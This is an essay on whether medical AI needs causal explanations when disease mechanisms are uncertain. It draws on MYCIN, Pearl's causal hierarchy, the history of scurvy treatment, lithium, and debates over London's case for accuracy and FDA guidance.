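# Causal knowledge and trust in medical AI explanations when disease mechanisms are uncertain

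## Causes, mechanisms and what an explanation of medical AI explains

Medical AI systems read scans, estimate risks and suggest diagnoses or treatments. Most of them learn from the records of past patients. A training algorithm finds patterns that link patient data to a diagnosis or an outcome, and the model applies those patterns to new patients. A model may contain millions of numbers, and often neither the doctor who uses it nor the engineers who built it can explain how it reached a particular answer. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to provide such explanations. Its researchers disagree about what makes an explanation good, and much of the disagreement is about causes. A doctor who asks why a system suspects a disease tends to interpret the answer as a statement about what is making the patient ill. But the system may have learned nothing about causes, and the causes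 of many diseases are still uncertain.

### A rule and its reason

The difficulty predates machine learning. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. It was an expert system, which reasoned with if-then rules that medical specialists had helped write. One rule concerned an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

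William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he understood every word of that rule but could not see why it was correct. Clancey wrote out the causal chain behind it in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. When a young child takes tetracycline, the drug binds in growing bone and teeth through a chemical process called chelation, and the permanent teeth discolour. People regard discoloured teeth as a harm, so the doctor should choose another drug.

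MYCIN contained none of this but still performed well. For an ordinary patient, the steps between the child's age and the advice never change, so a program loses nothing by skipping them. They matter when the patient is unusual. Clancey points out that tetracycline will not kill a child, but the infection might. A doctor who knows that the rule exists to protect teeth can deliberately break it.

Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a dangerous tick-borne infection, is a real example. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends doxycycline, a tetracycline, as the first choice at every age, and its *Clinical Care of Rocky Mountain Spotted Fever* warns that other antibiotics carry a higher risk of death. Many doctors still followed the old rule. According to CDC, 80% of clinicians in a 2012 national survey chose doxycycline for suspected spotted fever in patients over eight,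 but only 35% chose it for younger children. Children are five times as likely as adults to die of the disease, and CDC thinks doctors' hesitation to prescribe doxycycline may be part of the reason.

The causal chain was enough to show that saving a child's life matters more than protecting the child's teeth, but not how often a short course of doxycycline stains teeth. In a study summarised by The Medical Letter, researchers examined 271 children on a Native American reservation and found no staining in the 58 who had taken doxycycline before the age of eight or in the 213 who had not. Zero out of 58 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the study does not prove the drug harmless to teeth. It does make the case for giving the drug stronger than the mechanism alone suggested. When the result came out, CDC's *Misperceptions Keep Kids from Getting Lifesaving Treatment for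 Tickborne Diseases* (2015) said that the label's warning about teeth may do more harm than good for patients with spotted fever.

Knowing the mechanism also helps when something happens that no rule covers. Clancey's example is an outbreak of meningitis from *Coccidioides*, a fungus of California's San Joaquin Valley, among people in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally had to visit the valley to be exposed, but this time freak winds had carried the fungus to them. A doctor who knew how people come into contact with the fungus could make sense of cases that a program with a rule about travel could not.

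### Association, causal effect and mechanism

These examples involve three kinds of knowledge. An association is a regularity in data that makes one thing useful for predicting another, whether or not either causes the other. A causal effect is the change in an outcome that would result from intervening to change something and letting everything else respond. A mechanism is the set of parts and steps in the body through which a cause produces its effect. Clancey graded MYCIN's causal rules in a similar way, borrowing from earlier work by Peter Szolovits and Stephen Pauker. Some rules were only correlations. For most, the rule's author knew which thing caused which but not under what conditions, and for a few, the process was well understood.

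An explanation of a mechanism has no natural stopping point. The tetracycline chain leaves out which molecules take part in the chelation and under what conditions, and explaining those details soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied with being told that the drug stains the teeth. Clancey holds that the right stopping point depends on what the listener already knows and wants to do.

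The distinction between association and causal effect is sharper and has a notation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, often called seeing, doing and imagining otherwise. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025) set out these levels for medicine in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*.

Seeing is the level of P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y among people in whom one observes X. Doing is the level of P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y if someone intervened to set X. The two probabilities can differ widely. In an invented population, 30% of people smoke, 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, and 80% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have yellow-stained fingers. Stained fingers are a good predictor of cancer in this population, since 8.9% of people with stained fingers get it, against 1.7% of people with clean ones. But if everyone's fingers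 were dyed yellow, or everyone's were scrubbed clean, 3.7% would get cancer either way, because the stain does nothing to the lungs.

Smoking is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two things go together even if neither affects the other. Writing s for whether a person smokes, the two quantities are:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, s) × P(s|X)

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, s) × P(s)

Both formulas average over smokers and non-smokers, and they differ only in the weights. The first uses the share of smokers among people with stained fingers (87%), and the second uses the share in the whole population (30%). The second formula gives the right answer only if s covers all the confounding, which the data alone cannot establish. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatment at random, so no prior trait of the patients can systematically affect who gets it.

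Randomized trials are sometimes impossible, since researchers cannot, for example, order a random half of a population to smoke. The statistician Ronald Fisher long insisted that the correlation between smoking and lung cancer proved nothing about causes. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, use this dispute to introduce the causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In this case, one arrow runs from smoking to tar deposits in the lung and another from tar to cancer. Researchers can gather evidence for each arrow separately to estimate the effect of smoking without assigning anyone to smoke. The estimate depends on a set of assumptions, chiefly that smoking causes cancer only through tar.

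The third level, imagining otherwise, concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened to a particular patient had something been different. Even a perfect trial may not answer this. If half of all patients recover on a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may cure every patient who would have stayed ill and prevent recovery in every patient who would have got well. The trial figures are identical in both cases, but only in the second would a patient who took the drug and recovered have stayed ill without it.

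According to Mesinovic and colleagues, the theorem behind these examples is that nobody can derive answers at a higher level from information at a lower one without adding causal assumptions. Neither more data of the same kind nor a more sophisticated model removes the need for those assumptions. The paper places standard machine learning at the first level, but the questions patients bring to doctors, such as "will this drug help me?", belong to the second and third. High accuracy in predicting outcomes is therefore not evidence that a system can identify what would change them. A system can still answer patients' questions if it learns from trial data or if its builders state their causal assumptions openly so that others can challenge them.

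None of the three levels requires a mechanism. One can know P(Y|do(X)) precisely without knowing how X affects Y. Boge and Mosig argue that researchers should first show that a treatment works, since it is futile to ask how it works before then.

### Two questions in one "why"

"Why did the AI say that?" can be a question about what made the model give its output or about what is making the patient ill. The limits of MYCIN's WHY command show how different these two questions can be. When the program prompted a doctor to enter whether a patient was a "compromised host", the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed that the answer would help establish whether the patient was immunosuppressed. After a second WHY, it displayed that this was relevant to whether the patient had received steroids. After a third, it printed the rule it was working towards, which was that in bacterial meningitis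 with only circumstantial evidence, steroid treatment points to *E. coli* and a few related bacteria.

MYCIN printed the rules it was using, so its explanation described the program exactly. But the explanation left out the medical reason, so it did not help the doctor understand the disease. Steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body start an infection. MYCIN had no record of this mechanism, so, Clancey explains, WHY could only mean "how is this information useful?"

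Modern systems are far harder to inspect, and researchers have built tools to look inside them. Many of these tools produce post hoc explanations, in which a separate method identifies, usually approximately, what drove a trained model's output. One common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. SHAP is the best-known method. For images, the scores become a heatmap that colours the pixels by their weight in the decision.

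Boge and Mosig describe a case in which a heatmap could be useful. A system for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals had learned to recognise images from an emergency-room machine, because the patients X-rayed there had pneumonia more often. The true explanation of the model's output is that the image came from that machine. A heatmap that highlighted the machine's signature would help an engineer find the fault, but it would give a doctor no information about the patient's lungs. If the heatmap had highlighted a patch of lung instead, the doctor would have learned which area the model used but would still have to work out what the patch meant. Boge and Mosig conclude that heatmaps can help to catch a model that relies on a confounder, but that the methods behind them are not based on a definite view of what a valid explanation is. They want explanations in biomedical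 AI to meet the standard of scientific ones, which make claims that an experiment could refute.

The term "counterfactual explanation" adds to the confusion. XAI researchers use it for the smallest change to an input that would flip the model's output. In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, a review of what philosophers of medicine can teach the field, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) commend a pneumonia detector that displays a minimally altered version of the patient's X-ray, one that the model would have classified differently. They are right that this reveals more about the model than a heatmap does. But it changes only the image, not the disease, and counterfactuals at Pearl's third level concern what would have happened to the patient.

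### Relying on a tool, trusting a doctor

Explanations matter to doctors and patients largely because of trust. Mattioli and Pelillo adopt Stephen Holland and David Stocks's distinction between reliance, specific trust and general trust. Reliance is an everyday expectation of competence, such as patients have of hospital procedures. Specific trust arises when a patient is vulnerable and the right treatment is uncertain, and it includes the belief that the doctor will weigh that patient's own needs. General trust is an unconditional sense of safety. Trusting a doctor therefore involves trusting both the doctor's skill and the doctor's commitment to the patient.

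Software has no commitments, so on this account it is hard to see how people could do more than rely on it, though Mattioli and Pelillo themselves later write of physicians trusting AI tools. Both reliance and trust can have good or bad grounds. Trust is warranted when it rests on good evidence that the system is right for the task, rather than on a feeling of confidence.

When a doctor uses medical AI, the patient trusts the doctor and the doctor depends on the system. Mattioli and Pelillo also include the hospital or other institution, which must judge whether the system fits its professional and ethical standards. Patients can rarely inspect the system themselves, so how well founded their trust is depends on the doctor's reasons for confidence in it. If that confidence came from a persuasive but inaccurate explanation, the patient relies on the same mistake and has no way of noticing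 it.

Persuasive but inaccurate explanations are common, and some are useful. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. The sign was sound, but biologists had already discredited the explanation when Clancey wrote about it, and it would have been worthless as a reason to trust a diagnosis. XAI researchers make the same distinction between a plausible explanation, which sounds right to the listener, and a faithful one, which matches what the model did. Even a faithful explanation may describe a model that is wrong about the disease.

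Mattioli and Pelillo propose three design principles for explanations in medical AI.

- Explanations must support intervention. Treatment aims to change the course of a disease, so designers should check whether an explanation picks out something that would alter the outcome if a doctor altered it. Feature scores and heatmaps carry no such guarantee.
- Explanations must suit the person who receives them. A physician needs enough causal and statistical detail to justify a treatment, a patient may need a clear account that connects symptoms to causes, and a regulator needs something to audit.
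- Designers must measure trust directly. High accuracy does not show that doctors trust a system for good reasons, and neither does a questionnaire on which users say they liked the explanation.

The first principle is the most demanding, but its authors call for counterfactual or mechanistic explanation only when a doctor must justify an intervention. They accept that feature attribution may be enough when the aim is only to tell someone their risk. That seems right, because a patient who wants to know whether to prepare for a long hospital stay needs a good forecast and can learn the cause later.

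The third principle leaves out what a good measurement would look like. Showing that an explanation increases trust is not enough. A useful test would check whether doctors follow the system more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Mattioli and Pelillo offer a conceptual framework and have not yet systematically evaluated existing methods, so it is unclear whether explanations that meet the first two principles would pass such a test.

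They also overstate their case when they write that opacity directly undermines a clinician's reasons for believing a system trustworthy, since a record of tested accuracy is also a reason. They reject the view that medicine often succeeds without robust causal models and should therefore put accuracy first, but anyone who asks AI for mechanisms has to consider how many medicine can supply.

### How much medicine leaves unexplained

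The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, whom Mattioli and Pelillo cite, hold that a causal claim in the health sciences needs both statistics showing that the cause makes a difference and a mechanism that could produce that difference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that a drug is safe and has some efficacy, but it does not require a known mechanism, as *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, an overview of methods for finding out how drugs work, notes. The overview gives the example of metformin, a treatment for type 2 diabetes that entered clinical trials in the 1980s. How it works is still unclear.

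Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA between 2013 and 2023*, examined every novel drug that the FDA and its European counterpart, the EMA, approved in that period. They class the mechanism as "unclear" for 49 of the FDA's 583 drugs (8%) and 12 of the EMA's 424 (3%). Most of the difference comes from drugs that only the FDA approved, which account for 32 of the 49. Lau and Seifert interpret the gap as a sign that the FDA tolerates more uncertainty.

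According to two widely cited figures, 7% of approved drugs have no known target, meaning the molecule in the body on which the drug acts, and up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) looked for the missing targets. They took 1,382 approved drugs from a standard database and excluded special cases such as skin treatments and diagnostic agents, which left 78 with no listed target. They then compared each drug's chemical structure with molecules known to act on about 2,500 targets, and searched the literature for confirmation. These steps, along with an updated database, reduced the list to 13. To the team's surprise, other scientists had already published most of the missing targets, but the databases did not include them.

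Knowing a drug's target helps explain how the drug works, but the target is only the first step of a mechanism, and accepted targets can be wrong. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found no direct evidence in the literature for the accepted view that benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, acts on histamine and muscarinic receptors. When they tested the drug on those receptors, it had no substantial effect. A doctor could have sounded well informed when giving a patient the accepted explanation of benzquinamide, but the explanation would have been wrong.

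Pathophysiology, the disordered bodily processes that produce a disease and its symptoms, is often far less certain than where a drug attaches. Doctors diagnose migraine and major depression from patients' reports and behavior, since no blood test or scan confirms either. A model can learn to predict such a diagnosis very well because the diagnosis is a pattern of symptoms. If the same model also named the underlying process, that explanation would be a hypothesis, and the doctor would need to know that before repeating it to the patient.

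## Scurvy and lithium: treatments proved to work before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribe metformin without knowing how it works. Some philosophers think doctors should also be allowed to use medical AI without an explanation if careful tests show that it is accurate. Their opponents reply that people can't predict how a treatment will go wrong if they don't understand how it works. Both sides cite scurvy. Some sixteenth-century sailors already knew that citrus fruit cured the disease, but chemists did not isolate vitamin C until 1932. In between, the British navy adopted the cure, almost rid its fleets of scurvy, and then switched to a juice that barely worked.

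### Lind's twelve sailors

Scurvy rots the gums, weakens the legs and can kill. On one ship in Lord Anson's voyage round the world in the 1740s, at least 380 of 510 men died of it, according to Ulrich Tröhler's history for the James Lind Library. Accounts of that voyage drew the attention of James Lind, a naval surgeon.

On 20 May 1747, aboard the warship *Salisbury*, Lind chose twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were "as similar as I could have them". He housed them together, fed them the same basic diet and gave each pair a different treatment for a fortnight. One pair drank a quart of cider a day. Other pairs took elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid), vinegar, sea water, or a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients. The last pair ate two oranges and a lemon a day, but the fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two was fit for duty, and the other recovered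 well enough to nurse the rest. Lind saw no remarkable change in the men who took the paste, the sea water or the vinegar (*Excerpt from James Lind*, 2023).

Lind's scurvy trial was almost certainly not randomised, although Boge and Mosig describe it that way. Milne (2012), in *Who was James Lind, and what exactly did he achieve?*, notes that Lind never stated how he assigned the treatments. Lind wrote that he gave sea water to two of the sickest men, so he assigned at least one pair based on their condition. That would make sea water look worse than it was, but it does not explain why the men on citrus recovered so quickly.

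In *Putrid gums and 'Dead Men's Cloaths'*, Sutton (2003) compared Lind's account of the trial with the captain's log, the muster roll and the weekly roll-call. Lind wrote that about a tenth of the crew had scurvy when the trial began, but the roll-call never lists more than one or two sick men during the voyage, and usually lists none. Some historians suspect that Lind invented the trial. Sutton thinks it more likely that the navy did not count scurvy as sickness.

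Even if Lind's account of his trial is entirely true, the result rests on two men who ate citrus fruit, but the case for citrus was much broader. Richard Hawkins had called oranges and lemons a certain remedy after a voyage in 1593, and the East India Company's surgeon-general recommended carrying lemon juice in 1617. Lind knew of many such reports and wrote that the fruits had "stood the test of nearly 200 years". His trial added a comparison under equal conditions.

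Lind drew a muddled conclusion from his trial. His account of it fills four pages of a 450-page book and has no heading of its own. He thought that scurvy came from faulty digestion and excretion, which bad air, poor diet and lack of exercise made worse. According to Milne, he never clearly stated that citrus juice cures scurvy. In the 1772 edition he wrote that lemon juice had relieved many hundreds of his patients, but he also recommended an infusion of malt and blamed confinement on board for much of the disease. Milne believes that Lind, although one of the first people to test a treatment fairly, was reluctant to recommend treatments whose action he did not understand.

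### What "citrus cures scurvy" left out

The causal attribution "citrus cures scurvy" doesn't specify which ingredient is responsible, what destroys it, or what could replace it. Lind faced all three problems as soon as he tried to make the cure practical.

Fresh fruit rots on long voyages, so Lind recommended heating the juice for hours until it thickened into a syrup, which he called "rob". He promised it would stay effective for years. In *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, Hughes followed this and several of Lind's other recipes in a modern laboratory and measured the vitamin C.

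| Remedy | Vitamin C in the raw ingredient | Vitamin C in the prepared remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orange rob | 3.84 g in the juice of 25 oranges | 1.92 g when made, 0.50 g after 28 days |
| Bottled gooseberries | 65 mg per 100 g | None after five weeks |
| Spruce beer | 55 mg per 100 g of leaves | About 0.5 mg per 100 ml when fermented, none after storage |
| Pickled onions | 4.5 mg per 100 g | None measurable |

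These losses could easily have confused an observer at sea. Between 5 and 10 mg of vitamin C a day may be enough to prevent scurvy, and by Hughes's figures, a tablespoon of four-week-old rob still held about 9 mg. A daily spoonful might therefore have worked early in a voyage and failed later. James Cook's surgeon found rob useful in several cases, but Cook had a low opinion of it.

Lind had no reason to expect the problem. He thought that antiscorbutics (remedies for scurvy) worked by correcting the effects of hard, dry food, and on that theory, heating or pickling them should do no harm. He never tested rob against fresh fruit the way he had tested fruit against vinegar.

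Hughes also points out that the original trial involved a lot of luck. Lind seems to have picked six remedies that ships' surgeons already favoured. If he had replaced the fruit with mineral water, all six would have failed. A popular manual by the preacher John Wesley listed nettle juice and watercress as well as citrus. If Lind had picked his six from that manual, every man would probably have recovered, and he would have learned little about what the remedies had in common.

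### From lemons to limes

In 1754, the year after Lind's book appeared, the navy's Sick and Hurt Board rejected a proposal to supply sailors with fruit juice. Tröhler does not consider this unreasonable. The board was receiving many suggestions about scurvy, and lemon juice was an old one. The board also had a cheaper candidate in malt, which the Irish doctor David Macbride promoted on the theory that scurvy was a form of putrefaction. Cook gave malt to his crews, lost almost nobody to disease on his voyage of 1772 to 1775, and praised it to the Royal Society. But he also took on fresh vegetables wherever he could, and malt was associated with healthy sailors on his ships because he provided both.

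By one account, a fleet that left for India in 1793 with plenty of lemon juice reached Madras after nineteen weeks without a case of scurvy or a stop in port. The physician Gilbert Blane used this result to persuade the Admiralty, which approved a general issue of lemon juice in 1795. According to the summary in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, the historian Brian Vale gives more credit to admirals who had made their own decisions in the field, and attributes some of the delay to a shortage of citrus. The naval hospital at Haslar had once treated hundreds of scurvy patients at a time, but it received only two in the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars.

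Nobody in 1795 could explain why lemon juice worked against scurvy, but good evidence of results was enough to end the delay in using it. Cost, spoilage, supply and a popular rival treatment explain much of the delay in the first half-century. This fits poorly with Boge and Mosig's view that the treatment's long troubles came from a lack of explanation. Tröhler's account for the James Lind Library gives their view some support, since he thinks the medical establishment might have taken Lind's trial more seriously if it had rested on a theory.

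Their argument fits the nineteenth century better. In 1860 the navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with limes from British plantations in the West Indies. The blog Idle Words (2010) explains that people used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for any citrus, so the switch did not look like a change of medicine. The navy did not notice for years that the lime juice was weaker, because steamships had shortened voyages so much that few sailors went long without fresh food.

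Polar explorers still spent months away from fresh food, and their voyages exposed the difference between lemon and lime juice. The crew of the *Investigator*, which carried lemon juice to the Arctic in 1850, stayed remarkably free of scurvy for two years. The *Alert* and the *Discovery* carried lime juice to the Arctic in 1875, and both crews had severe scurvy by the end of the first winter.

Many doctors kept their confidence in fresh vegetables and lime juice even then. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) is typical in describing their value as a long-standing "article of medical faith".

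By then a rival theory that blamed a poison in badly preserved tinned food had gained ground. Others blamed dirt and damp, or too much acid in the blood. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (2011) dates general acceptance of the deficiency theory to about 1920, and some doctors did not accept it until chemists isolated the vitamin.

### What the discovery of vitamin C settled

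Researchers narrowed down the ingredient by experimenting on guinea pigs, which also get scurvy and could be fed one food at a time. *Scurvy*, a German history of the disease, recounts that in 1918 lemon juice still protected the animals after chemists had removed its citric acid. Lind's trial had already hinted that acid was not the cure, since four of his men took other acids, diluted vitriol or vinegar, and did not recover as the men on citrus did.

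Albert Szent-Györgyi had extracted vitamin C as a sugar-like crystal before anyone knew that it prevented scurvy, and Norman Haworth worked out its structure. The chemistry then explained earlier observations. Heat and air break the vitamin down, and copper speeds this up, which is why juice that had touched copper vessels failed. Lime juice contains less of the vitamin than lemon juice. Rats make their own and so never get scurvy, while guinea pigs and humans have to eat it.

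Most of these answers came from identifying the ingredient. In the body, vitamin C helps enzymes build stable collagen, the protein that holds gums, skin and blood vessels together. This mechanism explains why scurvy makes gums bleed, but a navy buying juice did not need to know it. The navy needed a more precise causal claim than "citrus cures scurvy" and a way to measure the vitamin C in a bottle.

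In principle, the navy could have avoided its mistake without that knowledge by testing rob and lime juice against fresh lemons, just as Lind had tested lemons against vinegar. But the fruit, heating, storage and containers all changed, and nobody could run a trial for every combination. Someone who knows the active ingredient can tell which changes matter and check them easily. With some laboratory equipment, Hughes learned in a few weeks what had taken the navy decades to learn.

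### Lithium and aspirin

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade began giving lithium to patients with mania in the late 1940s, after a mistaken theory about a poison in their urine led him to inject guinea pigs with lithium salts. Randomised trials have since confirmed that lithium works in bipolar disorder. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, but Boge and Mosig note that it remains unclear whether each one produces the benefit or only the side effects.

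Lithium is still much easier to manage than lemon juice was. It is a chemical element, so heat and storage cannot destroy it, and no supplier can replace it with a weaker substance under the same name. A blood test shows how much a patient has absorbed. Doctors know that the kidneys remove lithium and that dehydration or certain painkillers can push it to dangerous levels. But they do not know how it steadies mood, and they lack a good way to predict which patients it will help or a basis for designing a safer substitute.

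Aspirin shows how understanding a drug's mechanism can help explain its side effects and guide the design of new drugs. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane explained that it works mainly by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, so the discovery helped explain why aspirin can cause stomach bleeding. Drug companies later used this knowledge to design painkillers that were gentler on the stomach. One of them, rofecoxib (Vioxx), worked as intended, but it took a trial to show that it also raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew it in 2004.

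### London's case for accuracy

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used lithium and aspirin as examples in a five-step argument against a general demand that medical AI be explainable. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on that demand and found no consensus, but they call London the figurehead of its opponents.

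1. People expect experts to justify advice with causal knowledge because some experts can. A structural engineer can calculate why a bridge will stand.
2. Medicine is rarely like that. Its knowledge of underlying causes is patchy, and many treatments came from experience long before anyone could explain them.
3. Where causal knowledge is patchy, the results of rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories that are supposed to explain them.
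4. Doctors' own judgement is opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an unusual patient often relies on associations learned from experience and cannot fully spell them out.
5. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand costs some patients a correct diagnosis. Without evidence of an offsetting benefit, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

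London concludes that regulators should require tested accuracy and limit each system to the tasks it has been tested for. He wants developers to try systems on data from varied settings, then compare them with standard care in prospective trials that measure outcomes patients care about. The limit on tasks is important because, in his view, even a model that scored asthma as protective in pneumonia was correct for predicting deaths under usual care, though not for deciding who needs treatment.

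The fifth step assumes that the more accurate system is harder to understand, which is sometimes false. When a simple model performs as well as an opaque one, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one.

### Plausible theories that harmed patients

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which London supports with cases in which a convincing theory misled doctors. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes. They believed that the cancer spread outwards in an orderly way, so removing more tissue would prevent more recurrences. The theory was wrong, but generations of women had this disfiguring operation before randomised trials showed that less drastic surgery gave similar survival.

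London's second case is the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET). Beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, can neutralise molecules that damage cells, and people who ate more of it in fruit and vegetables had less lung cancer. Both the mechanism and the association suggested that supplements would help prevent the disease. CARET gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, or a placebo, to more than 18,000 smokers, former smokers and workers exposed to asbestos. The investigators stopped the trial early, in 1996, because the people taking the supplements had 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths than those taking the placebo.

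The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is an even clearer example. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so many doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. CAST enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to stay on it or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

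The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as intended. But extra beats can be a sign of a damaged heart without being the cause of death, and in damaged hearts the drugs themselves could trigger fatal rhythms.

*Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) describes another case. Dopamine increases urine flow, so doctors gave it to protect patients' kidneys. They stopped after trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

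These cases show that a plausible mechanism cannot replace a trial, but they were selected as failures, so they do not show that mechanisms are useless. London also notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. But the odds depend on how good the causal evidence is. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs whose targets had support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to succeed. In 2019 London could also point to the failure of every attempt to treat Alzheimer's disease by attacking amyloid plaques, but lecanemab, which removes amyloid, has since modestly slowed decline in a large trial.

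### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Lithium is an imperfect comparison for an opaque AI system. A randomised trial of lithium measures its causal effect, even though its mechanism is unknown. An accuracy study of an AI system usually measures only how well its output matches a diagnosis or outcome in existing records, which is an association. A system may therefore be very accurate without anyone knowing whether using it affects patients.

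Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) make a related objection in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, though they accept that London's examples count against a total ban on opaque systems. Patients benefit from an accurate output only if doctors respond to it well, and doctors may ignore or misread a system they do not understand. A slightly less accurate system that they can interpret might therefore do more good. CAST supports the general point, because accuracy, like the steadier heartbeats in that trial, does not guarantee that patients do better. The prospective trials London calls for would meet the objection, since they test the doctor and the system together, but few systems that rely on accuracy figures alone have passed one.

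A second difference is that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information, as Carissa Véliz and colleagues point out in a reply that Pierce and colleagues quote. People also design algorithms and can choose to make them clearer, whereas nobody chose how aspirin works. Developers can freeze a model, which answers part of the first point, but they cannot hold the conditions in a hospital constant. One critic in Blackman and Veerapen's review gives the example of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

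In this respect a medical AI system resembles lemon juice more than lithium. A change in scanners, patients or record-keeping can remove whatever made it work, even though its name stays the same. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can guard against this without an explanation of each output, by checking whether the training data included patients like theirs. That check would catch a difference in age or ethnicity, but not one that nobody thought to record, such as the switch to limes.

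Even the meaning of an output can vary between models. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among models designed to predict it. Many left out urine output, although it was the part of the standard definition that best predicted how patients would fare. A doctor who hears that such a model is 90% accurate needs to know which definition it uses.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma take a middle position. They doubt that transparency tools solve the problem, because a tool that explains an opaque algorithm may itself be opaque. They think doctors can justifiably believe an algorithm's results if a reliable process produces them, and they look for evidence of reliability in validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a record of past use. Their view is close to London's, but they require more than a single accuracy figure. They add that a result's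 reliability does not determine what a doctor ought to do with it.

Christian Herzog rejects the attitude that "whatever heals is right". He argues that explanations help doctors and patients talk to each other and allow the medical profession to learn from its own practice. A doctor who sees why a system reached a surprising answer may notice something worth investigating. This is a benefit if the explanation is faithful to the model and someone then tests the idea.

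Pierce and colleagues argue that accuracy is usually enough for treating today's patient, because a doctor in a busy intensive care unit needs a sufficient reason to act and cannot investigate the underlying biology of every case. Causal explanations help future patients, they argue, by showing why a treatment fails in some people and helping researchers improve it. They also insist that a causal theory does not justify a treatment until a trial has confirmed it.

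This seems broadly right, but the line between today's patient and tomorrow's is less clear than it sounds. A patient at a hospital with different equipment may need causal knowledge now, because the accuracy figures come from somewhere else. The sailors on the *Alert* were in that position, because the excellent evidence from the lemon-juice years was about a different drink from the one they were given.

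### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Russo and Williamson argue that causal claims in the health sciences need both statistical and mechanistic evidence. The strongest form of this thesis would undercut London's argument if it were true. Its supporters often cite Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna who in 1847 made his colleagues wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women in labour. The death rate from childbed fever fell from about 11% in 1846 to just over 1% in 1848. Many doctors still rejected his explanation, and handwashing won general acceptance only after germ theory supplied a mechanism.

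Critics reply that this account should not be a standard to follow, because women died while doctors waited for a mechanism. The philosopher Donald Gillies argues that researchers had good reason to accept that smoking causes heart disease before they had established how. Jeremy Howick, also a philosopher, argues that strong trials can be enough on their own, and cites cases like CAST to show how often reasoning from mechanisms fails.

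Defenders of the thesis can reasonably reply that a causal claim requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. A large, well-run trial can provide that evidence by ruling out chance and bias. Lithium meets this weaker requirement because nobody doubts that it does something in the brain. An opaque AI system would also meet it if it improved patients' outcomes in such a trial. London would accept most of what this version of the thesis requires. Only the strong version, which requires knowing the mechanism's details, conflicts with the lithium case.

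The details of a mechanism matter more when doctors want to apply a result outside the conditions of the trial. Lind's fruit cured sailors on the *Salisbury*. Whether heated juice or West Indian limes would do the same was a separate causal question, and answering it required either another trial or knowledge of what was in the fruit.

### Drug labels and decision software

US regulators treat unexplained drugs and unexplained software differently. FDA rules require a drug's label to summarise what is known about its mechanism. If nobody knows the mechanism, the manufacturer must state that on the label, as lithium's manufacturers do, but may still sell the drug.

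The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, updated in January 2026, covers software that advises doctors. It interprets a law that exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's logic or methods, the data they used and the validation results. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, however well its developers explain it.

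The FDA's rules for algorithms and pills require different kinds of explanation, though the rule for algorithms can look stricter. The "basis" of a recommendation need not be a mechanism. A program that suggested lithium could cite the trials and treatment guidelines, and a doctor could check them without knowing what lithium does in the brain.

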